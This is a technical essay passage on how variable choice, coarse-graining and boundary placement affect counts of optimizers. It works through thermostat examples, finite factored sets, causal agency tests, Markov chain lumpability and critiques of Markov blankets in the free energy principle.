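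A linear change of variables can't separate every linear system into independent processes. If the leak is below two, the same loop oscillates, and no linear change with real numbers separates the output from the temperature. One-way influence can also prevent separation. If the two rooms are sealed, their thermostats have equal gains, and a sensor in the warm room drives a small extra heater in the cool one, then A has only one eigenvector and no linear change removes the influence.

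When the rates all differ, the modes are the only linear variables that separate the system, apart from changes of scale. Nonlinear changes of variables can also separate it, so the modes are not the one correct description. In the leaky rooms, (S − 40)² decays at a rate of 2, as does the gap's error. G + (S − 40)² therefore also approaches 2, and its rate of change depends only on its own value, so it forms another independent pair with S.

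Nonlinear systems usually have only approximate modes, which hold for small disturbances around a resting point. Suppose neither thermostat can add more than two degrees an hour. If the warm room is at 17 and the cool room at 19, the total is 36 and rises at one degree an hour. If the temperatures are swapped, the total is still 36 but rises at three degrees an hour. So when disturbances are large, the total's rate of change depends on the gap. Some chaotic systems can't be separated at all. The Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, behave chaotically and have three variables, so if they split into independent parts, each part would have only one or two. A smooth process with so few variables and no outside input can't be chaotic, so no change of variables could split the Lorenz system this way.

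### Statistical independence is easier still

If random draughts disturb the two leaky rooms independently and equally strongly, the room temperatures have a long-run correlation of one third, because the wall passes part of each disturbance to the other room. The total and the gap have a correlation of zero. If the draughts' effects follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the total and the gap are jointly Gaussian, so zero correlation means they are independent. The statistical test therefore agrees with the influence test that the room temperatures are dependent and that the total and the gap are independent.

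A linear change of variables can make any set of jointly Gaussian variables independent. A scatter plot of two such variables forms an elliptical cloud, and rotating the axes to line up with the ellipse removes the correlation, which is enough to make jointly Gaussian variables independent. Rescaling the new variables to equal variance turns the ellipse into a circle, so any further rotation gives another independent pair. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe this as an old problem in factor analysis, where no amount of data can show which rotation recovers the original factors. They add that, in the linear case, the problem is solved if the factors are non-Gaussian.

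The sum and the difference of two fair dice are uncorrelated but not independent, because a sum of twelve forces the difference to be zero. Someone who saw only the sum and the difference could recover the dice by looking for linear combinations that are independent. Independent component analysis uses this idea to try to recover unknown sources from their mixtures, such as two voices from the recordings of two microphones.

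The solution fails again when the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing can be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions that differ in nontrivial ways. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) summarizes a construction from their fuller 1999 paper, which gives, for any two random variables x₁ and x₂, a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁. Independence alone would then let us treat any observed variable as one of the original sources, which the 2018 paper calls absurd.

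For continuous quantities such as temperatures, we can get independent variables by replacing one quantity with a rank. When the warm room is at 21.3 degrees, for example, we rank the cool room's present temperature among its temperatures at all the other moments when the warm room was at 21.3. Whatever the warm room's temperature, the rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so it is independent of that temperature. No information is lost, because the warm room's temperature and the rank together determine the cool room's temperature. We could equally have kept the cool room's temperature and ranked the warm room's. So for any two continuous processes, however tightly coupled, some choice of variables passes the statistical test at a single moment.

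Watching the system over time narrows the choice of variables. In the draughty rooms, the rank depends only on C − W/3, with both temperatures measured from their resting values. That quantity is independent of W at any one moment, but it rises by an extra 4/9 of a degree an hour for each degree the warm room is above its resting temperature, so the pair fails the influence test. Among linear changes of variables, only the total and the gap pass both tests. Hyvärinen's *Publications* lists later methods that use a similar idea, recovering sources from nonlinear mixtures by making assumptions about how the sources develop over time.

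### Which variable is derived?

Every change so far has started from existing variables. Judea Pearl's standard method for inferring causes from statistics also starts with a list of variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021), a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the results depend heavily on this list, that this dependence goes unacknowledged, and that a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason from the wrong one. Garrabrant instead starts with only a set of possible states and considers every way of dividing it into variables.

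In his framework, a variable is any way of sorting the states into groups. A factorization is a collection of variables, each with at least two groups, such that choosing one group from each variable always picks out exactly one state. A finite factored set is a finite set of states together with a factorization. A set of four states has four factorizations, a set of six has 61, and a set of twelve has more than 13 million. A set with a prime number of states has only the trivial factorization, a single variable that puts each state in its own group.

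Garrabrant's simplest example is two bits and whether they are equal. A hall light with a switch at each end works the same way, if the lamp is on exactly when the switches are in different positions. The system has four states, and any two of its three variables (left switch, right switch and lamp) determine the third, so each pair is a factorization of those states.

A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's.

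| Factors | History of the left switch | History of the right switch | History of the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left switch, right switch | Left switch | Right switch | Both switches |
| Left switch, lamp | Left switch | Left switch and lamp | Lamp |
| Right switch, lamp | Right switch and lamp | Right switch | Lamp |

Suppose Ana flips the left switch for reasons of her own, while Ben watches the lamp and moves the right switch to get the light he wants. Most people would choose the two switches as factors and treat the lamp as derived. If Ben's wishes have nothing to do with Ana's switch, though, the left switch and the lamp are better factors, and the position of the right switch is derived, even though Ben moves it directly. Ana and Ben are orthogonal when described by the left switch and the lamp. When described by the two switches, they are entangled, which is Garrabrant's word for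 variables that aren't orthogonal.

We can sometimes use records to choose between factorizations. Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Suppose the left switch is up 70 percent of the time and the lamp is on 20 percent of the time, independently. Then the right switch is up 62 percent of the time. Both switches are up 56 percent of the time, but if they were independent this would be 43 percent, so they can't be the factors. Nor can the right switch and the lamp, which are also dependent. If each variable had been evenly split, all three pairs would have been independent and we couldn't have used the record to choose between them, just as we can't use data to choose between rotations of a circular Gaussian cloud.

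Garrabrant also proves that if the left switch and the lamp are orthogonal and the lamp isn't constant, the left switch comes before the right one in every model that fits, including models with hidden variables. He reads this partly as a fact about concepts. A symbol might be 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. Someone could describe it instead with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour words, "bleen" for a blue 0 or a green 1 and "grue" for a green 0 or a blue 1. Garrabrant suggests that number and colour are better concepts partly because they are more primitive, though he calls this part of his paper speculative. The draughty rooms give a reason for caution, because in a record of temperatures at single moments the total and the gap are independent and the room temperatures are dependent, even though each draught blows into one room.

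Ordinary causal graphs, which represent variables as dots and influences as arrows, handle derived variables badly. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) consider several quantities, their average, and a noisy reading of the average. Suppose the quantities are room temperatures and the reading comes from a thermometer. Once we know the average, the separate temperatures don't help predict the reading, and once we know the temperatures, the average doesn't help either. A graph that represented both facts would also have to make the reading independent of everything else, which is false, so no graph can represent these independences exactly. Histories avoid the problem because they apply to any function of the factors. They can also depend on what the observer already knows. Two separately tossed coins have separate histories, but if we know that they landed the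 same way up, each coin's history includes both tosses.

A change of variables can also remove entanglement in quantum theory. Two quantum bits are entangled when no separate description of each captures their joint state. Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd (2004), in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced*, show that the standard entangled states of two quantum bits are no longer entangled when described by two other properties, roughly whether the bits match and whether the two alternatives are combined with a plus or a minus sign. They argue that the available measurements and interactions determine which subsystems are meaningful. Liu and Sun, in *On the relative quantum entanglement with respect to tensor product structure*, prove that any given state is unentangled under some division into subsystems, provided the number of dimensions isn't prime.

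### Causal tests of agency depend on the variables too

Although the adaptation test relies on experiments instead of correlations, the experimenter still has to decide which variables to include, and the labels "decision" and "utility" depend on that choice. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct.

When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and correctness, Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels the blueprint a decision and correctness a utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if the temperature scale changed. The thermometer is neither. If a modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision, since a change of scale would lead to a different thermometer. If the modeller instead leaves out correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility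 that the blueprint serves. Kenton and colleagues don't regard these labels as contradictory. Leaving out the blueprint changes the thermometer's mechanism from how blueprints turn into thermometers to how likely each kind of thermometer is.

All three models contain one agent, but leaving out a variable can also change the count. Suppose a cook decides how much salt to put in a soup and how much sugar to put in a pudding, and the diner's satisfaction is the soup's quality plus the pudding's. If satisfaction is in the model, it is the utility for both decisions, so the procedure colours them as one agent. Kenton and colleagues note that when a utility is missing, the variables that feed into it take its place. Without satisfaction, soup quality becomes the utility for the salt decision and pudding quality becomes the utility for the sugar decision. Nothing connects the two, so the procedure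 counts the cook as two agents.

Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that they know how to measure and intervene on, and to ensure that no value of one variable rules out a value of another. The last condition excludes a model that contains both room temperatures and their total, but allows one that contains only the total and the gap.

Their method also needs the modeller to say which variables are mechanisms, which fix how other variables respond to their causes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the method doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. They describe a mouse that sees whether cheese is on the left or the right, moves, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. They model this once with ordinary variables and once with some of them labelled as mechanisms. They consider the two versions essentially the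 same causal model, yet the method finds an agent only in the one with labelled mechanisms.

Kenton and colleagues partly answer the objection. If the mouse plays the game many times, a change to a mechanism lasts through every round, so the mouse can learn about it, while a change to an ordinary variable affects only one round. The label therefore has some physical basis. But the modeller still has to decide what counts as a round, and a mouse that looks for the cheese every time adapts within a single round. So the objection seems right about systems that nobody has already divided into rounds.

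MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of goal-directedness that doesn't depend on which variables are labelled as mechanisms. It scores how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues some goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and a perfect mouse scores 0.69. The measure still depends on which variables the modeller includes. The score can be misleadingly low if the system pursues something the modeller left out, and it can change if the modeller records an outcome on a fine scale instead of as a yes or no. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness in the chosen variables, since the system may still have a goal.

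## How can a coarser description merge two optimizers or hide their interaction?

The total and the gap together contain the same information as the two room temperatures. A coarser description leaves out some of that information, so it can merge two optimizers into one, or keep both and hide the connection between them.

### An actor and its critic

Kenton and colleagues describe a standard design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. A critic outputs Q, a list of the rewards it predicts for each available action, and an actor picks an action A. The action influences the state of the world S, which determines the reward R. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction matches the reward.

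Suppose going left earns 2 and going right earns 5. The critic predicts 2 and 5, and the actor goes right. An experimenter then changes where left leads, so that going left earns 8. If she holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor still goes right, because its utility depends only on the predictions. If she lets the critic adapt, the predictions become 8 and 5, and the actor goes left.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure holds everything else fixed, so it finds that the critic's rule responds directly to changes in how the state works and that the actor's rule doesn't. The actor's terminal link comes from Y, and the critic's comes from W. Nothing connects the two links, so the procedure counts two agents.

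Suppose a modeller includes only the action, the state and the reward. With the critic left out, it is no longer held fixed, so the rule for choosing actions now responds to every change in where the actions lead. The procedure finds one decision, A, and one utility, R, so it counts one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard both this description and the more detailed one with the critic as accurate.

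The choice between the coarse and detailed models matters when asking whether the program has an incentive to influence the world. Under a standard single-agent analysis, an agent has an incentive to influence any variable on a path from its decision to its utility. In the coarse model, those variables include the state and the reward. The analysis doesn't apply to the detailed model, which has two agents, the actor and the critic. Kenton and colleagues think that model would need a new concept to capture the two agents' joint influence.

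The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised a third way to model the program, which treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the machinery. Single-agent analysis of this model shows no incentive to influence the state or the reward, because neither lies on the path from the critic's predictions to its utility. Kenton and colleagues call the model a mistake, since the program as a whole does try to influence both.

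The one-agent model also requires the critic to be right about actions the actor doesn't take. The critic's utility doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the prediction for the action the actor picks. In the original set-up, suppose the critic predicts 2 for left and 0 for right, but going right would earn 5. The actor goes left and earns 2, as predicted. Both parts are doing as well as their own utilities allow, but the program as a whole isn't maximizing reward. Kenton and colleagues assume the critic is right about every action when they define Q as the expected reward for each one.

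### Hidden dependence

Let X be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let Y be its parity (even or odd). X and Y share one bit of information, because X determines Y. If we record X only as low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), they share none, because each group contains one even number and one odd number. X and Y therefore count as separate under the statistical test. Recording only whether X is even would discard just as much detail but keep the whole shared bit.

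This can happen in only one direction. The data-processing inequality states that for any coarse-grainings f and g,

I(f(X); g(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y).

To see why, split the shared information into two parts:

I(X; Y) = I(f(X); Y) + I(X; Y | f(X)).

Neither part can be negative, so the first can't be larger than the whole. Doing the same for Y completes the argument. In the example, the first part is zero and the second is one bit. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar split to show that a system's coarse states never carry more information from one moment to the next than its detailed states do.

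If we coarsen each process separately, we can hide statistical dependence between them but can't create it. We can create it if the new variables mix the two processes. Suppose two sealed rooms are each too cold half the time, independently of each other. One alarm rings when at least one room is too cold, and another rings when both are. Whenever the first alarm is silent, the second must be silent too, so the alarms are dependent although the rooms aren't.

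The influence test has no such protection, even when we coarsen each process separately. Suppose X is a clock that repeatedly counts 0, 1, 2, 3, and Y is an unconnected clock that alternates between even and odd, started in step with X. Each clock's next state depends only on its own present state, so the influence test counts them as separate. Now record X only as low or high. If X is low, its next reading is equally likely to be low or high, but we can tell which if we know Y. Y therefore appears to influence X, with a transfer entropy of one bit.

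The same coarsening has removed the statistical dependence between the clocks' present states and made Y appear to influence X. But moving Y by hand would not change what X does. The apparent influence also disappears if we keep the previous reading of X, because two lows in a row are always followed by a high.

### Grouping the states of a Markov chain

In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell called a chain lumpable if its states can be sorted into groups so that the sequence of groups is itself a Markov chain. Atay and colleagues restate Kemeny and Snell's criterion, which is that for any two groups, every state in the first must have the same total probability of moving to the second.

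Suppose a warm room and a cool room are sealed off from each other, and each has its own thermostat. Each room is either comfortable or uncomfortable, so the pair has four possible states. A comfortable room is still comfortable an hour later with probability 0.9, and an uncomfortable room becomes comfortable in that time with probability 0.5.

| Comfortable now | Both comfortable next hour | One comfortable next hour | Neither comfortable next hour |
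|---|---|---|---|
| Both rooms | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Warm room only | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Cool room only | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Neither room | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The two middle rows are identical, so we can group them and record only the number of comfortable rooms. This number has its own transition probabilities. It tends towards two, spends 69 percent of the time there in the long run, and recovers after a disturbance. At this level of description, the two thermostats have merged into one optimizer.

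If a record shows only whether both rooms are comfortable, predicting its next state requires knowing its history. When only one room is uncomfortable, the chance that both will be comfortable next hour is 45 percent, but when both are uncomfortable it is 25 percent. The longer the discomfort has lasted, the more likely it is to involve both rooms, so the chance that it ends within the hour falls from 44 percent to about 42.

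The number of comfortable rooms works as a description only because the rooms are interchangeable. If the cool room recovered with probability 0.2, the chance of both rooms being comfortable next hour would be 0.18 when only the warm room was comfortable and 0.45 when only the cool room was. Those two states could then no longer be merged, although each thermostat would still work independently. Atay and colleagues prove that such symmetry is enough for lumpability. Without it, grouping usually fails, and *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) describes the loss of the Markov property as typical.

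*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that putting every state into a single group trivially meets its conditions for a consistent coarse description. *Coalescence in Markov chains* (2025) excludes such cases by requiring a non-trivial grouping.

Kemeny and Snell's criterion guarantees that the groups form a Markov chain for any choice of starting probabilities, which *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* calls strong lumpability. Weak lumpability requires only that they do so for at least one choice. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin every minute but displays each result a minute late. Its state consists of the displayed toss and the one waiting to be displayed. The display looks like a series of independent coin tosses, so it is a Markov chain, but anyone who can see the waiting toss knows what the display will show next.

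We therefore can't tell from a coarse record alone whether the process it describes runs by itself. Atay and colleagues define a stricter condition, informational closure, which requires that knowing the detailed state not improve a prediction of the next coarse state. The number of comfortable rooms meets this condition, but the coin display does not.

### Does the coarse variable evolve on its own?

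Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, develop a similar condition into a measure. They start from flocks of starlings, which look like single things with a life of their own although they consist entirely of birds. If X is the detailed state and Z = f(X) is a coarse variable, Z is dynamically independent when

I(Z_now; X_past | Z_past) = 0.

The left-hand side is the transfer entropy from X to Z, which measures how far Z is from evolving on its own.

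Barnett and Seth give the example of a galaxy, where the average position and total momentum of the stars can be predicted perfectly without tracking any individual star. An arbitrary summary of the stars almost certainly could not be predicted this way, and both expect the same of the vast majority of coarse-grainings. They acknowledge that conserved quantities, such as total momentum, are trivial to predict from their own values.

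In the leaky rooms with random draughts, the total of the two temperatures is dynamically independent, but the warm room's temperature isn't. These verdicts are the same whether we describe the detailed state by the two temperatures or by their total and gap, because transfer entropy doesn't change when we relabel the detailed state without losing information. So this test depends less on the choice of state variables than the influence test does, although someone still has to propose the coarse variable.

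A variable can be dynamically independent without describing a single optimizer. In a room with two opposing proportional thermostats, the temperature evolves on its own between the set points, so a temperature record there can't show that there are two thermostats. A dynamically independent variable also doesn't have to be predictable. *Software in the natural world* (2024) notes that a noise process can meet the criterion with no causal structure behind it.

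If two coarse variables are both dynamically independent, neither can help predict the other, because anything we learn from either is already contained in the detailed state. They therefore pass a version of the influence test that uses their whole pasts, even though they can overlap. In the sealed rooms, the number of comfortable rooms and the comfort of the warm room are both dynamically independent, so the test counts the whole building and one of its rooms as two separate processes.

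The statistical test avoids this mistake, since the building is more likely to have two comfortable rooms when the warm room is comfortable. An intervention also avoids it, because making the warm room comfortable changes the number of comfortable rooms. Kenton and colleagues' advice on choosing variables rules out this pair too, because if no rooms are comfortable, the warm room can't be.

### Separate for an hour, connected for a week

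Few real systems pass these tests exactly. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), Herbert Simon and Albert Ando studied systems that come close, which Simon called nearly decomposable. The variables in these systems form groups, with strong links within each group and weak links between them. Over short periods, each group behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods, the variables within each group settle into a fixed relation to each other, and the groups affect each other through aggregates such as totals or averages.

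Simon illustrated the idea with a building whose rooms contain cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. A fan controller in each room acts to equalize the temperatures of its two cubicles, cooling the warmer one and warming the cooler one by five degrees an hour per degree of difference. Each cubicle also shares a wall with one in the other room, and the temperature on each side of this wall changes by 0.01 degrees an hour per degree of difference across it.

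If someone warms one cubicle by four degrees, half an hour later both cubicles in that room are about two degrees warmer than before, and the other room has warmed by only 0.01 degrees. An observer who checks every half hour and ignores effects this small will count two separate processes. After 100 hours, the first room is 1.14 degrees warmer than before and the other is 0.86 degrees warmer. We can predict this from the average temperature of each room, without knowing which cubicle in the first room was warmed.

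The time between observations can therefore reverse the verdict, just as the choice of variables can. But weak links don't always produce strong effects in the long run. They do in this building because neither fan controller corrects the average temperature of its room, so heat has time to cross the wall and connect the two optimizers. If each cubicle also had a thermostat with a gain of 1, the thermostats would remove the disturbance before much heat could cross, and the other room would never warm by even 0.01 degrees.

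### Grouping the outcomes of a choice

A coarser description can also change which options an agent has. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a choice by a matrix. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the possible states of its environment, and each entry is the resulting world. This matrix is called a Cartesian frame, and it represents one way of dividing an agent from its environment. Rows with the same entries count as one option, and columns with the same entries count as one state of the environment.

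In one of their examples, an agent can ask for chocolate or not, and the food available is only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If the agent likes the two fruits equally and we record only how much it enjoys the snack, these four possibilities reduce to two, depending on whether chocolate is available, but the agent still has two options.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the matrices to define a subagent. It can be one member of a team, whose environment includes the other members. It can also be an agent that has committed itself to using only some of its original options. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, an online post about the framework, illustrates both kinds with Alice and Bob, who are choosing between cake and pie. Alice can pick either dessert or let Bob decide. In the post, the worlds record only the dessert. If they also record who decided, Alice's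 matrix is:

| Alice's option | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| Choose cake | Cake, Alice decided | Cake, Alice decided |
| Choose pie | Pie, Alice decided | Pie, Alice decided |
| Let Bob decide | Cake, Bob decided | Pie, Bob decided |

If we treat Alice and Bob as a team, the team has four options, one for each world in the matrix. Alice is a subagent of the team, but the team isn't a subagent of Alice, because she can't guarantee by herself that Bob will choose cake.

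The post groups the worlds by dessert, which leaves the team only two options, cake and pie. If Alice commits to never letting Bob decide, the last row disappears, the two columns become identical, and her matrix is the same as the team's. The team is therefore equivalent to Alice with this commitment, which makes it a subagent of the original Alice. She is still a subagent of the team, so each is a subagent of the other.

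Grouping worlds can create a subagent relation in this way, but it can't destroy one, because the options still combine as before and only the outcome labels are coarser. It can, however, leave a subagent with nothing to choose. If we record only who decided, Bob's choice between cake and pie makes no difference, so he has a single option. Alice has two, deciding herself or leaving it to Bob, and her matrix is identical to the team's without any commitment. A Cartesian frame doesn't have to include anyone's goals, so it can't show whether Alice or Bob is an optimizer, but it does show that Bob can't steer the outcome under this description.

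## How does the place of the boundary change the verdict?

Suppose a hallway lies between two rooms. Each room has a thermostat with a gain of 1, and the hallway has no thermostat. One degree of difference across a wall changes the temperature on each side by one degree an hour, and independent draughts of equal strength disturb all three spaces. Let X and Y be the room temperatures and B the hallway temperature, each measured from its resting value. To say whether the rooms are separate, we must first decide whether to leave the hallway out, count it as part of X's process, or treat it as the boundary between the two processes.

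If the draughts have Gaussian effects of a suitable strength, the three temperatures have a precision matrix with the rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2). A precision matrix is the inverse of a covariance matrix, and in a Gaussian system a zero in it means that the two corresponding variables are independent given all the others. Here the zeros are in the entries for X and Y, so once we know B, the best estimate of X is B/2, and learning Y doesn't improve it.

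Inverting the matrix gives X and Y a variance of 3/4 each and a covariance of 1/4, so their correlation is 1/3. If we leave the hallway out, the rooms share 0.085 bits of information and the statistical test counts them as one process. If we include the hallway in X's process, that process shares 0.292 bits with Y, because the hallway touches Y's room directly. If we treat the hallway as the boundary and know its temperature, the rooms share no information and the test counts them as two processes.

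Knowing the hallway's temperature is different from holding it fixed. If someone holds it fixed, heat from one room never reaches the other. If we only read a thermometer in the hallway, a heater in X's room will still warm Y's room later, even though the two rooms' present temperatures are independent given the reading.

### Markov blankets

The hallway temperature is a Markov blanket for X. A Markov blanket is a set of variables B that, once known, makes X independent of all other variables Y, so that P(X, Y | B) = P(X | B) · P(Y | B). Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for causal graphs. In a graph without loops, a variable's smallest blanket generally consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

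Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, explain Markov blankets with a burglar alarm example adapted from Pearl. Movement in the house or a power surge can set off the alarm, and two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear it. John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm has not rung. A call from Gloria makes a call from John more likely, unless we already know whether the alarm rang. John's Markov blanket is therefore the alarm and his tinnitus.

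Gloria and John look joined if we leave out their common cause and separate if we condition on it. An unrecorded channel such as the hallway also makes them look joined. Conditioning on a common effect, however, makes unrelated causes dependent. Movement and power surges are unrelated, but once we know that the alarm rang, ruling out a surge makes movement more likely. The blanket therefore has to include the other causes of a variable's effects, and an observer can't make a verdict safer just by conditioning on more variables.

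### Do blankets mark real boundaries?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a larger role. His free energy principle describes living things, and many other systems, as minimizing a quantity called variational free energy. The principle divides a system into internal states λ, external states ψ and a blanket between them. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) divides the blanket in turn into sensory states s, which affect internal states but are not affected by them, and active states a, which affect external states but are not affected by them. The free energy is

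F = −ln p(s, a, λ) + D,

where D measures how far a guess about the external states, encoded by the internal ones, lies from their true distribution given everything else. Minimizing F would make the inside of the blanket behave as if it were inferring what lies outside.

In a 2013 simulation, Friston let particles interact through short-range forces in a viscous fluid. He recorded which particles had electrochemical effects on which others, labelled the eight most densely connected ones as internal, and traced their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the eight like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the result depends on choices that Friston didn't justify. He ignored the Newtonian forces between the particles, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a different graph. They also find the membrane unsurprising, because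 the forces acted only at short range.

"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" mainly objects that the literature confuses Pearl blankets, which are features of a model, with Friston blankets, which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. It illustrates the difficulty with the knee-jerk reflex. Either a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can activate the motor neurons in the spine. If the command is an internal state, its blanket contains the spinal neurons and also the hammer, because the hammer is another cause of the neurons' activity. This makes the doctor's hammer part of the patient's boundary. Counting the spinal neurons as internal doesn't solve the problem, because a kick from someone else can also move the leg, and the kick then enters the blanket.

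Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the location of the blanket depends on where the modeller stops adding causes. The hammer strikes a tendon and not a neuron, so adding the tendon to the graph would remove the hammer from the blanket, but there is always some cause closer still.

They also quote a 2018 paper in which Kirchhoff and colleagues say that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary agent that optimizes the evidence for its own existence. Taken literally, this would make the unheated hallway an agent, since the two room temperatures are its blanket. A blanket may help us identify where a process ends, but we need other evidence to show that the process is an optimizer.

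*The empire strikes back* (2021) defends the principle by arguing that the two kinds of blanket are one construct in two mathematical settings, static inference and random processes that unfold in time, and that we can read the principle as a modelling tool. Wanja Wiese also defends it, in a commentary printed with Bruineberg and colleagues' article. He grants for the sake of argument that the principle can't establish where a system's boundary lies, but points out that many metaphysical theories of the mind assume such a boundary too. In his view, the principle's main contribution is to treat internal states as representing probabilities of external ones.

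On either reading, Markov blankets can't settle how many optimizers there are. If a blanket is a modelling tool, the verdict is relative to a model, and if the boundary is an assumption, we can't use it to establish where the boundary is. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, argue for a continuum between the two readings but agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from the modelling use. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) goes further and places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", arguing that anyone who wants to learn from her own interventions needs a model of her own boundary.

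### Two definitions that come apart

Friston's 2013 paper defines the blanket by direct influence. External states must not act directly on internal or active states, and internal states must not act directly on external or sensory states. Later papers define it by the statistical independence of internal and external states given the blanket. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) proves that neither condition implies the other.

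The hallway meets the statistical condition but not the influence condition, because both rooms act directly on B, which is therefore neither sensory nor active. The opposite can happen if the hallway is divided by a partition that leaks like the walls. Each room then acts directly only on its own half, so the influence condition holds. If the draughts are equal everywhere, the statistical condition also holds. But if the draughts reach only the rooms, the statistical condition fails, because X and Y still have a correlation of 1/4 given the temperatures of both halves.

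This is because the two rooms have been exchanging heat for a long time, and the present temperatures of the halves don't capture all of that history. Another commentary printed with Bruineberg and colleagues' article makes the general point that a blanket's present state doesn't usually separate the two sides, but its whole past does, provided we also know the starting states or they no longer matter. So a boundary may have to include past states as well as present ones to separate two processes.

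The partitioned hallway also raises a doubt about the names "sensory" and "active". If X's room is the inside, the half beside Y's room is sensory, but it influences X only through the active half. Biehl and colleagues show that this is true of every system that meets both the influence condition and a further restriction used in later work, and they question whether the names still fit.

Biehl and colleagues also prove by counterexample that Friston's original lemma is wrong as stated. According to the lemma, we can always rewrite the motion of the internal and active states as a descent in F. This requires the slope of D to be zero in the relevant directions. Friston infers that D itself is zero, so that the internal states encode the correct distribution, but D can have zero slope without being zero. They leave open whether the argument can be repaired.

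Friston and his co-authors responded in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), which, according to Bruineberg and colleagues, partly acknowledged the inconsistency and added more detailed conditions for a blanket. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a thesis by one of Friston's collaborators, says that before the project began, the principle was a physicist's intuition without rigorous foundations, and sets out to supply them. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a reply to a separate critique, Sakthivadivel accepts that the version based on states is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectures that a version based on whole paths would work more widely.

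*A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency, still uses blankets, but not as its foundation. It first picks out a system by other criteria, such as how the system organizes and controls itself, and then uses blankets to redescribe it. This order also seems safer for counting optimizers.

### Scoring a proposed boundary

Another approach is to propose a boundary and measure how well it does. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, treat an individual as a collection of variables that carries information from its past into its future. If S is the present state of the system, E the present state of its environment and S′ the system's next state, their three main measures are:

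- A* = I(S′; S), how well the system predicts its own next state. They call it organismal individuality.
- nC = I(S′; E | S), how much the environment adds to that prediction. They call it environmental determination.
- A = I(S′; S | E), how much the system adds for someone who already knows the environment. They call it colonial individuality, and take it from earlier work in which Bertschinger and colleagues proposed it as a measure of autonomy.

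A* includes predictions that could be made from either the system or its environment, while A leaves them out. Suppose two unconnected clocks alternate between odd and even, in step. If one clock is the system and the other its environment, A* is one bit because the system's current state predicts its next state. A is zero because the other clock's current state predicts it just as well.

An on-off thermostat with a one-minute delay is an example with a controller. If the room is cold now, the heater will be on in a minute, and if the heater is on now, the room will be warm in a minute. The heater and room cycle through four states: on and cold, on and warm, off and warm, off and cold. An identical room next door, sealed off from the first, goes through its own cycle. An observer arrives at a random point in each cycle, and the environment is whatever she leaves out of the system.

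| What counts as the system | A* (bits) | nC (bits) | A (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First heater | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First heater and its room's temperature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both heaters and both temperatures | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Extending the boundary to include one more variable, the temperature of the first room, raises the system's autonomy from zero to two bits on both measures. It also reverses the result of the influence test, since nC is the transfer entropy from the environment to the system. Under that test, the system and its environment are joined when the boundary encloses only the heater and separate when it also encloses the heater's room.

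In the last row, the two rooms together score twice as much as either one alone, even though they are unrelated. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that A* and A can never fall as the system grows, so neither measure can locate a precise boundary. They suggest adding a penalty for size, though they aim to offer different views of individuality, not to find the best division.

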